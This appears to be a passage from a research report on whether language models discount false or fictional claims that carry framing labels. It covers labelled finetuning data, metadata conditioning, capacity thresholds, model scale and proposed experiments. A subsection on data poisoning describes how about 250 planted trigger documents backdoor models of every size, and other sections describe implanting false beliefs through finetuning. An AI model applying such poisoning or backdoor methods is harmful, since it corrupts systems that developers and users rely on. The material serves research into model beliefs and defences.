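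There are several reasons to doubt that more training would help. Llama 3 8B can already separate true statements from false ones before finetuning, so it does not start from scratch. Penman's long runs drifted towards belief and showed no late recovery, although 656 steps may be too few for one to appear. Most importantly, the small transformer never reached the second phase when every sequence was of the same kind, so extra steps would probably not help a model that sees only labelled articles about Holloway.

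Even if finetuning did reach a second phase, the model might still not discount the claims about Holloway. The small transformer learned to recognise statements that conflicted with its memorised associations, but here the claims about Holloway are the memorised associations. To discount them, the model would instead have to learn that the warning predicts something about claims elsewhere.

An experimenter could test the conjecture by training a model on labelled articles for many times the usual number of steps and measuring the model's belief in their claims throughout. A second run would add a few unlabelled documents that contradict the claims. Belief should eventually fall in both runs if the obstacle is too few training steps, but only in the second if the obstacle is the missing contrast.

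### Random errors and consistent ones

False statements in the work on truth co-occurrence were random, so the wrong capital of France could be any other city in the data. Falsehoods in novels are more consistent. Hogwarts is in the same place and has the same four houses throughout Rowling's novels. This difference could matter a great deal, because a model can learn a consistent falsehood as easily as a fact.

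Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, compares random and consistent errors. The main corpora contain 5,000 mathematical problems with solutions written out in English. Each problem appears twice, once solved correctly and once incorrectly, with nothing to mark which is which. In one corpus the errors are random, while in the other a single false rule produces every wrong solution to a given type of problem. Krestnikov trained small transformers from scratch on each corpus and tested which solution they assigned higher probability.

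Researchers normally measure this by comparing the probability of the correct solution with that of one incorrect solution, which can suggest a preference for correct solutions that the model doesn't have. Suppose a problem has one correct solution and ten incorrect ones, and the model has learned only that half of all solutions are wrong. It gives the correct solution a probability of 50 per cent and each incorrect one 5 per cent. The correct solution is then more probable in every comparison, although the incorrect ones together are just as probable.

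Krestnikov's alternative adds up the probabilities of all the incorrect solutions that the error generator could have written:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

A model that only reproduces the frequencies in the corpus scores exactly 50 per cent, however many forms the error can take. The table shows how much the results depend on the measure. For consistent errors, the table gives the share only for problems where both solutions have the same length, because shorter text tends to be more probable.

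| Model size (weights) | Random errors, pairwise accuracy | Random errors, share | Consistent errors, share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 49.3% |

With random errors, the largest of these models preferred the correct solutions by nine points, whereas pairwise accuracy would have suggested 37. The low shares for smaller models do not mean that they preferred errors, because small models also give probability to solutions that never occurred in training. On a related corpus with no false rule, the smallest model gave the correct solution only 64 per cent of the probability. On another corpus, where each problem appeared with only one kind of solution, a model with 12 million weights already preferred the correct solutions.

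When the errors were consistent, models in the main experiments showed no preference for the truth at any size. Models in a further series, with up to 3.08 billion weights, preferred the true solution in between 49.3 and 50.7 per cent of comparisons. The result also seemed to hold for Wikipedia text in which one name was always replaced with another, such as "France" with "Japan". The models followed the majority, whether or not it was right. They preferred the false solution in 72 per cent of comparisons when 60 per cent of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90 per cent when 80 per cent did.

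The paper's title comes from an explanation that Krestnikov no longer claims to have shown. On this explanation, training compresses its data, so it should favour the truth over a false system that takes longer to describe. The first version supported this with an experiment in which adding a second false rule raised pairwise accuracy from 47 to 79 per cent. On the new measure, the share went from 47.9 to 47.8 per cent. In the revised version, Krestnikov also withdraws the claims that models disfavour truth when errors are consistent and that the preference for truth over random errors appears at every model size.

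Whether the model can predict the error seems to matter more. In another experiment, a digit in the problem determined which of several wrong answers the corpus contained. Models that could learn this connection gave the correct solution a probability of 43 to 45 per cent, compared with 54 to 57 per cent when the errors were random. The correct solution was still more probable than the particular wrong one in the corpus, so the models had not simply adopted the error. They may just have been less sure of the right answer, but Krestnikov's saved results are not enough to confirm this.

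One consistent rule, which changed only the first multiplication in each problem, was an exception. With this rule, the 86-million-weight model gave the correct solutions a share of 55.6 per cent. Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this. So it would be too strong to conclude that training never filters out a consistent falsehood.

These corpora contain no frames, and mathematics is very different from biography and fiction. But the results make one answer to the Hogwarts objection less plausible, namely that models recognise fiction because false statements are inconsistent with each other. Rowling's statements and the Holloway articles are both consistent, and no correct biography contradicts the Holloway articles.

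### Labels that name the source

Most web pages' addresses give some idea of how far to trust them, but pretraining normally discards this information. Several groups have added such labels back to the training data. A web address at the top of a document is the closest thing to a frame in pretraining research, so these studies might show whether frames work better when a model is trained with them from the start.

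In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on invented biographies and estimated how many bits of information about these people the models had learned. In one experiment, seven eighths of the training text was "junk", biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, most of whom never appeared in training. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, the junk cut the model's capacity for useful facts by a factor of about 20. When every useful biography also began with a special token, the junk cut capacity by only a factor of two. With the token and 300 repetitions, the loss disappeared.

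Without being told which biographies were useful, the model learned from the data that text after the token was worth storing. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a domain name such as wikipedia.org could have the same effect. The junk biographies were as true as the useful ones, but each appeared too rarely for the model to learn it. The experiment therefore shows that a label can affect how well a model stores the text that follows, but it does not test whether the model would disbelieve text without the label.

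Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested the idea on real web text. For the first 90 per cent of training, they put each page's domain name before its text and left the name out of the loss. For the last 10 per cent, they used text without domain names, so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7 per cent on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7 per cent after standard training on the same 160 billion tokens. Standard training needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score.

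The addresses did not have to be meaningful, since the average was again 56.7 when Gao and colleagues replaced each one with a random string, such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0". The model apparently benefited from knowing which pages belonged together, and did not need to know that one group came from an encyclopedia. This fits the experiments with random tags in finetuning, where models learned from the accompanying text how much to trust each tag. The improvement is therefore not evidence that models use what they understand about a source, as readers do when they discount a novel because they know what "novel" means.

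Gao and colleagues also trained a model with addresses throughout and then tested it without them. Its average score fell to 50.3 per cent, well below the result of standard training. What the model had learned was evidently harder to use without the label, which resembles context-gated recall. But the model had also never seen a text begin without an address, so it may simply have handled the unfamiliar format badly. Omitting addresses from the final tenth of training removed the problem, although this phase was too short to repeat most of the labelled pages. If a gate on fiction formed in a similar way during pretraining, a modest amount of unlabelled text might undo it.

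Of the ten benchmarks, TruthfulQA is the most relevant to false claims, because its questions are designed to elicit popular misconceptions. The model trained with addresses scored 38.5 per cent, against 35.2 for standard training. But selecting better pages or training on more data, with no addresses in either case, raised the score to 37.8, so there is little reason to think the addresses taught the model to discount poor sources.

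In a later study, *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion weights on up to 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. They compared full web addresses with labels for topic and format, and with a quality score from 0 to 5. Only the addresses made training faster. The quality score, which is the closest of these to a mark of reliability, brought no clear benefit, and combining it with the address removed the address's benefit. However, the score measured how educational a page was rather than whether its claims were true, and a collection chosen for its educational value may have contained few bad pages.

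Fan and colleagues could not reproduce the benefit of the method that removes addresses at the end of training, possibly because they used different data and benchmarks. They also found that addresses helped only when the test prompt was long. With five worked examples in the prompt, the model trained with addresses averaged 47.8 per cent, compared with 46.7 for standard training. With no examples, the averages were 46.9 and 46.7.

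### When labels make things worse

The reason the prompt's length matters also gives reason to doubt that labels will teach a model to discount. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of length using artificial languages in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* They built sentences in five levels, with a choice of two sets of grammatical rules at each level, which makes 32 possible grammars. A label could reveal the choices at one, three or all five levels. Half the training sentences had the label and half had a blank in its place.

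They then tested every model without labels. The models had almost the same average next-token loss whether or not they had trained with labels, but they differed greatly when completing a sentence from its opening tokens. The table gives the percentage of completed sentences that were grammatical.

| Levels revealed by labels in training | 5-token prompt | 10-token prompt | 25-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
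| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% |

A model trained with labels can often identify the grammar from the label, so it gets less practice at inferring it from the first few words than a model trained without labels. Higuchi and colleagues confirmed this with probes. After five tokens, the models trained with three or five levels of labels had almost no detectable information about which grammar was in use. With longer prompts, they matched the models trained without labels.

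These results suggest that training with explicit labels could make a model worse at inferring from a short prompt, such as a patient's question about Holloway, that the answer should be truthful. The comparison is limited because the grammars have no true or false sentences and a chat model's prompt contains other signs of what sort of answer to expect. Still, the problem occurred even though half the training sentences had no label, and it did not show up in the average loss at all.

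None of these studies tested whether a model discounts claims from unreliable sources. Allen-Zhu and Li measured how many facts a model could store, Gao and colleagues and Fan and colleagues measured how quickly it improved on benchmarks, and Higuchi and colleagues measured how well it followed a grammar. A model could do well on all of these and still repeat every claim from the least reliable site in its training data. Testing for discounting would require placing invented claims only on pages from web addresses with a poor record of accuracy, pretraining a model with the addresses visible, and then asking about the claims with no address in the prompt.

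### What else models read about Hogwarts

The remaining explanation for the Hogwarts case is that pretraining text also includes direct statements that Hogwarts is fictional, with no frame marking the statements themselves as fiction. They often appear in encyclopedia entries, film reviews, interviews with Rowling and tourist guides. To predict these texts well, a model has to produce "fictional" after "Hogwarts" in an ordinary factual context, which is much like the context of a plain question. It needs neither a general sense of truth nor respect for frames to do this. These texts are the unframed counter-evidence that made a gate worthwhile in the earlier worked example.

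The novels, by contrast, may contribute very little to the model's answer. A reader can tell from the cover or title page that a novel is fiction, but a model usually sees a passage from the middle. Fan and colleagues repeated the label at the start of each piece when they split a long document, but standard pretraining leaves most pieces of a novel unlabeled. So a model that knows Hogwarts is invented may have learned this from text about the novels rather than from any frame on the novels themselves.

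Pretrained models' success with famous fiction therefore doesn't by itself show that they respect frames. This success is consistent with the argument from the training objective but doesn't confirm it, because nobody in these studies removed the commentary on a novel from the training data to test its effect.

That experiment would be expensive with a full-sized model, but a smaller version is possible. Researchers could pretrain two models on the same mixture of text, including a set of newly written, clearly labeled novels. One model would also see reviews that call the characters fictional, and the other would see reviews of different books. The novels should be realistic, since a model may reject a school for wizards just because magic does not exist. If only the second model described the characters as real people, the reviews would explain the difference.

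A more careful version of the objection is that a model that reads thousands of novels together with their reviews might learn that people and places in text written like a novel are usually invented, and then apply this rule to a novel that nobody has reviewed. This is possible in principle, and Li and colleagues found a preference for newspaper text over text written like a novel, which is weak evidence for it.

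But the models in the labelled-document experiments had already been through pretraining of this kind, and finetuning still made them accept most of the plausible claims. If they had learned a general rule about fiction, it did not hold after finetuning on thousands of articles about one subject. The finetuning experiments can't show whether it would hold for a single unreviewed novel among millions of other documents.

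## What the account predicts about scale

Scale can mean the size of the model, the number of framed documents about each claim, or the number and variety of claims that appear under a frame. The number of documents can range from one novel that appears once in pretraining to ten thousand articles about Holloway. Developers often increase all three kinds of scale together, but the argument from the training objective gives some reason to doubt that a large enough model with enough text will learn to discount framed content.

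### When a model can afford a gate

A model has limited room in its weights, so a gate has a cost as well as a benefit. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, compare a well-trained model to somebody packing a knapsack: it fills its capacity with whatever lowers the loss most per bit. They apply this idea to facts, but it extends to gates. Suppose a gate takes $b$ bits to store and serves $N$ subjects, each of which appears in a share $f$ of the training documents. Let $I$ be the average loss that the gate saves on each of those documents, which is the mutual information between frame and claim. The gate is worth storing if

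$$\frac{N f I}{b} > \lambda(M)$$

where $\lambda(M)$ is the loss that a model of capacity $M$ could save by using one more bit for something else. This value falls as models grow, because a larger model has already learned the most useful things.

Every kind of scale makes the condition for a gate easier to meet. A larger model lowers the right-hand side, more documents per claim raise $f$, and more claims under the same frame raise $N$. But if the only documents about these subjects are labelled articles that agree with each other, $I$ is zero, so the whole left-hand side is zero and a gate is not useful at any scale.

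The inequality describes an ideal learner. Real training can produce a gate that saves very little, as it did for Zhou and Zhang's random sequences, or fail to produce one that the inequality predicts. The inequality also matters more for pretraining than for finetuning, where Penman's adapters had ample capacity to discount.

### Why storage alone does not settle the effect of size

If a model stores a claim independently of context, its belief depends on how strongly training has established the claim against what the model had already learned. Model size affects both. Suppose a set of articles raises a claim's logit by 5 in a small model and by 8 in a large one, because larger models learn more from each example. The claim about Holloway's opening hours starts at a logit of −4 in both, since neither model has any earlier information about him. The articles then raise the probability of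 the invented hours to 73 per cent in the small model and 98 per cent in the large one.

Belief in Ed Sheeran's Olympic victory could instead fall with model size. The claim might start at log-odds of −4 in the small model and −10 in the large one, which has learned more about sprinting. After training on the same articles, the small model would give it a probability of 73 per cent and the large model 12 per cent. Belief would then rise with size for one claim and fall for the other, even though both models store both claims without any gate, so neither trend could confirm or refute context-independent storage.

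Sutradhar and Roger expect that more capable models may be harder to convince, because they have stronger prior knowledge and are better at detecting conflicts with it. They worked with models of 7 to 27 billion parameters and left the effect of size to future work.

The table shows what each account predicts about belief when nobody supplies the frame. Its last column assumes that the data also include unframed documents that contradict the framed claims.

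| What increases | Context-independent storage | Context-gated recall | Training objective, with counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | No single direction | Stays low | Falls once the model can afford a gate |
| Documents per claim | Rises until the model knows the claim well | Stays low | May rise at first, then falls |
| Number and variety of framed claims | Little change for each claim | Stays low | Falls as one rule covers more claims |

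Without counter-evidence, the training objective gives no reason to expect any of these falls, and the outcome depends on the optimizer's inductive bias. Variety matters in the bottom row because a model trained with the frame only on articles about dentists could learn a rule that applies only to dentists.

### Claims that a model rarely sees

Gu and colleagues tested their capacity argument by mixing invented biographies into web text. Each biography gave five facts about a person, such as birth city and employer. They trained Pythia models of different sizes on the mixture and counted a fact as learned if the model completed it exactly.

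In one set of runs, biographies of 320,000 people made up a fixed share of the training text, between 10 and 40 per cent. The smallest models learned almost none of the facts. Above a certain size, accuracy jumped to more than 60 per cent, and that size was smaller when the biographies had a larger share. Increasing the share at a fixed model size produced a similar jump. A model with 410 million weights, trained on 1.28 million biographies, had near-zero accuracy when their share was 30 per cent or less and about 80 per cent accuracy when it was 40 per cent.

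Longer training hardly helped below the threshold. When biographies made up 20 per cent of the training data, a model with 70 million weights was trained on each one around 3,000 times and still learned almost nothing. On the knapsack account, the model could always lower its loss more by using its limited capacity for web text than for biographies.

Gu and colleagues derived how the threshold should depend on size. If the loss on web text falls as a power of model size with exponent $\alpha$, the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is

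$$f_{\text{thres}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

Their loss measurements gave an $\alpha$ of about 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. The exponent they measured on the biographies was 1.152. They found a broadly similar relationship in Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, using Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how often a fact appears in training text.

A small model may have a low belief rate for claims in an obscure novel simply because it has learned nothing from the novel, not because it discounts the claims as fiction. A larger model might learn the plot and repeat it as fact.

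If there is also unframed counter-evidence, the gate has its own threshold. In the earlier example of 900 framed documents and 100 that contradict them, a gate saved 0.325 nats per document, or about 0.47 bits. Suppose the claim and a gate for this one subject each take 10 bits to store, and the claim saves 10 bits whenever it appears. The claim is then about 21 times as valuable per bit as the gate. With the estimated $\alpha$, a model would have to be about 11 times as large to store the gate as to store the claim. Belief in the claim would rise with model size, stay high over that range and then fall.

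If one gate served 100 such subjects, it would be nearly five times as valuable per bit as a single claim, and there would no longer be a range of model sizes that store the claims without the gate. Nobody has measured how many bits a gate takes, so the factor of 11 only illustrates the argument. More generally, the account predicts that belief can rise and then fall with model size when there is counter-evidence. The capacity argument gives no reason to expect the fall without counter-evidence.

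The study also shows why experimenters should vary the number of claims separately from the number of documents per claim. When Gu and colleagues kept only 56 per cent of the biographies, while holding biographies' share of the training text fixed, accuracy in the 410-million-parameter model rose from near zero to about 40 per cent. Each remaining person appeared more often, which raised the facts above the threshold for learning. An experiment that spreads a fixed number of framed documents over more claims could reduce belief simply by making each claim too rare to learn.

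Supplementing a set of real Wikipedia biographies with short entries that restated a person's name, birth date and occupation also increased the number of facts learned, by up to 20 times. A short plain statement that Holloway is fictional might be more efficient counter-evidence than another long article, though nobody has tested this with framed claims.

### Counting poisoned documents

The threshold for biographies is a share of the training text. Research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful documents in a training set, seems to point instead to an absolute number of documents. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. The amount of training text grew with the size of the model, from 6 to 260 billion tokens. They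 added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish, then tested whether the trigger made the models produce gibberish.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but did not succeed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. In finetuning experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, the number of poisoned examples mostly determined success, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

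A nearly constant number of documents can be compatible with the falling threshold. If the training text grows in proportion to model size $M$, the number of documents at the threshold should fall as $M^{-\alpha}$. Between 600 million and 13 billion weights, the two estimates of the exponent imply a fall of between 37 and 58 per cent. An experiment that tests only 100, 250 and 500 documents could easily miss a fall of that size.

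The result may not extend to every kind of content. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 and 8 billion weights on 100 or 500 billion tokens, with book passages, biographies and test questions inserted up to 256 times each. They found that memorisation depends on how frequent a text is relative to the whole corpus. If a password appears only once, a model remembers it better when the corpus is smaller. The poisoned documents all teach the same simple habit, but a password has to be exactly right, so other text may crowd it out more easily. Wei and colleagues also found that models can forget inserted text if it stops appearing partway through training, so the effect of an old framed document may depend on when it appeared in training.

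Trigger attacks are also an imperfect comparison because they succeed if the model misbehaves when the trigger is present, whereas a disclaimer fails if the model believes the claim when the disclaimer is absent. The attacker wants the model to behave normally without the trigger. Clean text helps with this, because a model that produced gibberish everywhere would predict ordinary documents very badly. In the finetuning experiments, Souly and colleagues also included one refusal of a harmful request without the trigger for every harmful answer with it. Training on this data therefore strongly rewarded making harmful answers depend on the trigger, and the finetuned models kept refusing when the trigger was missing or slightly altered.

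Labelled articles about Holloway contain no such contrast. The poisoning results suggest that models of many sizes can learn a gate from a few hundred documents if the rest of the data make it useful. They do not show whether a larger model is more likely to learn one from labelled articles alone.

### Whether larger models are more gullible

In 2021 it looked as though larger models might be more likely to repeat falsehoods. On the benchmark of popular misconceptions from *TruthfulQA* (Lin et al., 2021), the largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17 per cent less truthful than one 60 times smaller. No model did significantly better than guessing on the multiple-choice version.

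*Inverse Scaling* (2023) classifies this trend as unwanted imitation, because a model that predicts human text better also reproduces common human errors better. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced DeepMind's Gopher model, cautions that the benchmark's creators collected questions adversarially against the largest GPT-3 model, which would lower that model's score. But the trend also appeared in other model families.

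These results no longer describe current models. Qwen3-8B scored 0.70 on TruthfulQA in Penman's tests before any finetuning, although it is close in size to the 6-billion-weight model that did badly in 2021. The versions of the test may differ, and newer models may have seen its questions during training. One score also can't establish a new trend with size, but it shows that a model of this size need not repeat the misconceptions. The old trend is therefore a poor basis for predictions about larger models today.

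TruthfulQA would be weak evidence about discounting even if larger models had continued to do worse on it. Most people who repeat a popular misconception believe it, so the training text rarely labels it as false. The lower scores showed that larger models imitated unlabelled errors more closely, which is not evidence that they ignored labels.

Two papers on false information in the prompt reach opposite conclusions about model size. *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) tested Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion weights and found that false statements in the prompt drew larger models less strongly towards the wrong answers they stated, although irrelevant and random text affected larger models more. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) found that larger models could be more easily swayed by deceptive evidence, and suggests that they integrate information in the prompt more effectively. The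 difference may come from the material, since a bare false statement is much less persuasive than a well-constructed argument.

Size may also affect whether a model can use markers of reliability. *It's All Training* (2026) describes models that learned to mark claims in their reasoning as confident or uncertain. The markers matched the factual quality of the output in models with about 350 million weights or more, but not in one with 56 million. However, the models write these markers themselves, and a model could use them well without discounting a training document that carries a warning.

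### What has and has not been varied

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, come closest to comparing model sizes within one family. They trained models on plain false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each false capital. They tested the models with direct questions and in a game. The game's rules select one of eight city cards based on the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is among four named cities.

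Model size made almost no difference in direct tests, where Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights preferred the false capital in 97 to 100 per cent of cases. It made more difference in the game. Compared with truthful training, training on false statements increased the choice of the false capital by 14.4 percentage points in the smallest model, but by only 4.0 and 3.1 points in the larger two.

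Even the smallest model's belief was shallow by this report's definition, which requires consistent answers. The decline with size is also hard to interpret because the smallest model was much worse at the task. After truthful training, it picked the right capital in the game only 56.5 per cent of the time, compared with 88.7 and 91.4 per cent for the others. The pattern also did not extend neatly to other families, where the increase was 10.3 points for Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights but 1.7 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion.

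These statements carried no labels. As of October 2026, no published study seems to have trained several sizes of one model family on labelled documents and compared how much each size discounts the documents' claims. Penman mentions no such comparison when summarizing the work by Mayne and colleagues, and lists larger models among the open questions for gradient editing.

Comparing Penman's 8-billion-weight Qwen model with the 70-billion-weight Llama model that Slocum and colleagues used would not fill this gap, because the studies differed in more than model size. Disclaimers weakened belief in implausible claims only in the larger model, but the models come from different families. The studies also used different claims, label wording and positions, numbers of documents, adapter ranks and scoring.

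| Kind of scale | Study | Models and range tested | Framing | Effect of an increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | Gu and colleagues | Pythia, 14 to 410 million weights | None | Facts learned only above a threshold size |
| Model size | Souly and colleagues | 600 million to 13 billion weights | Trigger before gibberish | 250 documents enough at every size |
| Model size | Tian and Rizoiu | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 3 billion weights | None | Direct acceptance stays high, use in the game falls |
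| Model size | Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) | Pythia, below and above 1 billion weights | Reliability tags | Discounting appears at about 1 billion and grows |
| Model size | Krestnikov | 3.5 to 86 million weights | None | Preference for truth over random errors emerges, but not over most consistent ones |
| Documents per claim | Slocum and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B, 500 to 40,000 documents | None | Belief rises |
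| Documents per claim | Penman | Qwen3-8B, up to 656 training steps | Labels before and after | Belief rises during training |
| Documents per claim | Wei and colleagues | 1 and 8 billion weights, up to 256 copies | None | Memorisation rises with share of corpus |
| Number of claims | Sutradhar and Roger | Qwen3-8B, 100 to 10,000 facts | Tag that states the fact | More acceptance of new facts in the tag |

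Only Penman's row involves labels that deny the claims, because Slocum and colleagues varied the number of documents without disclaimers. Penman also followed one model through training instead of comparing datasets of different sizes. The evidence on the number of claims is limited too, because Sutradhar and Roger kept the number of documents per fact at 100. Going from 100 to 10,000 facts therefore also multiplied the number of documents and training steps by 100, and part of the improvement could come from the extra training. But they found that adding documents about the same facts had a smaller effect, which makes it less likely that training alone explains the result.

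### An experiment that could settle it

A direct test would train several sizes of one model family on the same framed claims. Pythia would be a good choice because it ranges from 14 million to 12 billion weights, and its developers have published intermediate checkpoints with the information needed to resume pretraining. It is also where Krasheninnikov and colleagues saw discounting appear at about one billion weights. Pythia models are old and answer questions poorly, so researchers should repeat the main comparison with a newer family trained for conversation.

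The training data would mix ordinary web text with articles about several hundred invented people, each article under a warning that its contents are false. The first version would contain nothing else. In the second, half the people would also appear in a smaller number of unframed documents that contradict the articles, for example by giving a dentist different opening hours. The third would include the same contradictions but put the warning on articles and contradictions equally often, so that the warning no longer predicted which claim would follow. This third version would show whether a change in belief came from a gate or just from disagreement in the data.

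The researchers would then ask about every person with no frame, with the original warning, and with an irrelevant passage of the same length. They could apply the ratio $k$ that Wichers and colleagues used for traits, with the claim's logit in place of the trait. The ratio would be near 1 for ungated storage and near 0 for a gate. If the claim's logit barely rises even with the warning, the model has learned too little for the ratio to be meaningful. This check distinguishes a small model's ignorance from discounting, which a belief rate alone can't do.

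Larger models learn faster, so models of different sizes should be compared both after the same number of documents and at the point where they all predict the framed claims equally well. If belief in the claims differs between sizes only in the first comparison, the cause is probably faster learning. A difference in the second would suggest that size affects how the model stores the claim.

One set of runs would vary the number of documents per claim for the same claims, and another would vary the number of claims with the documents per claim fixed. Because adding claims also adds training steps, a control run should add the same number of steps on ordinary text. Another set of claims, like Sheeran's victory, should contradict facts that larger models know better than smaller ones. The tests should also include indirect tasks, because Tian and Rizoiu found that retraining a model on the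 truth restored its direct answers but not the decisions that depended on them.

If storage is purely context-independent, $k$ should be close to 1 at every model size and in all versions of the data. The argument from the training objective predicts that $k$ will fall in the second version, especially in larger models and when more people share the same warning. For framed people without counter-evidence, $k$ would fall only if the model had learned a general rule about the warning. A steady fall with size in the first version, where the data give no reason to gate, would count most against the expectation that labels will keep failing in larger models. It would mean that gradient descent itself becomes more likely to produce gates as models grow.
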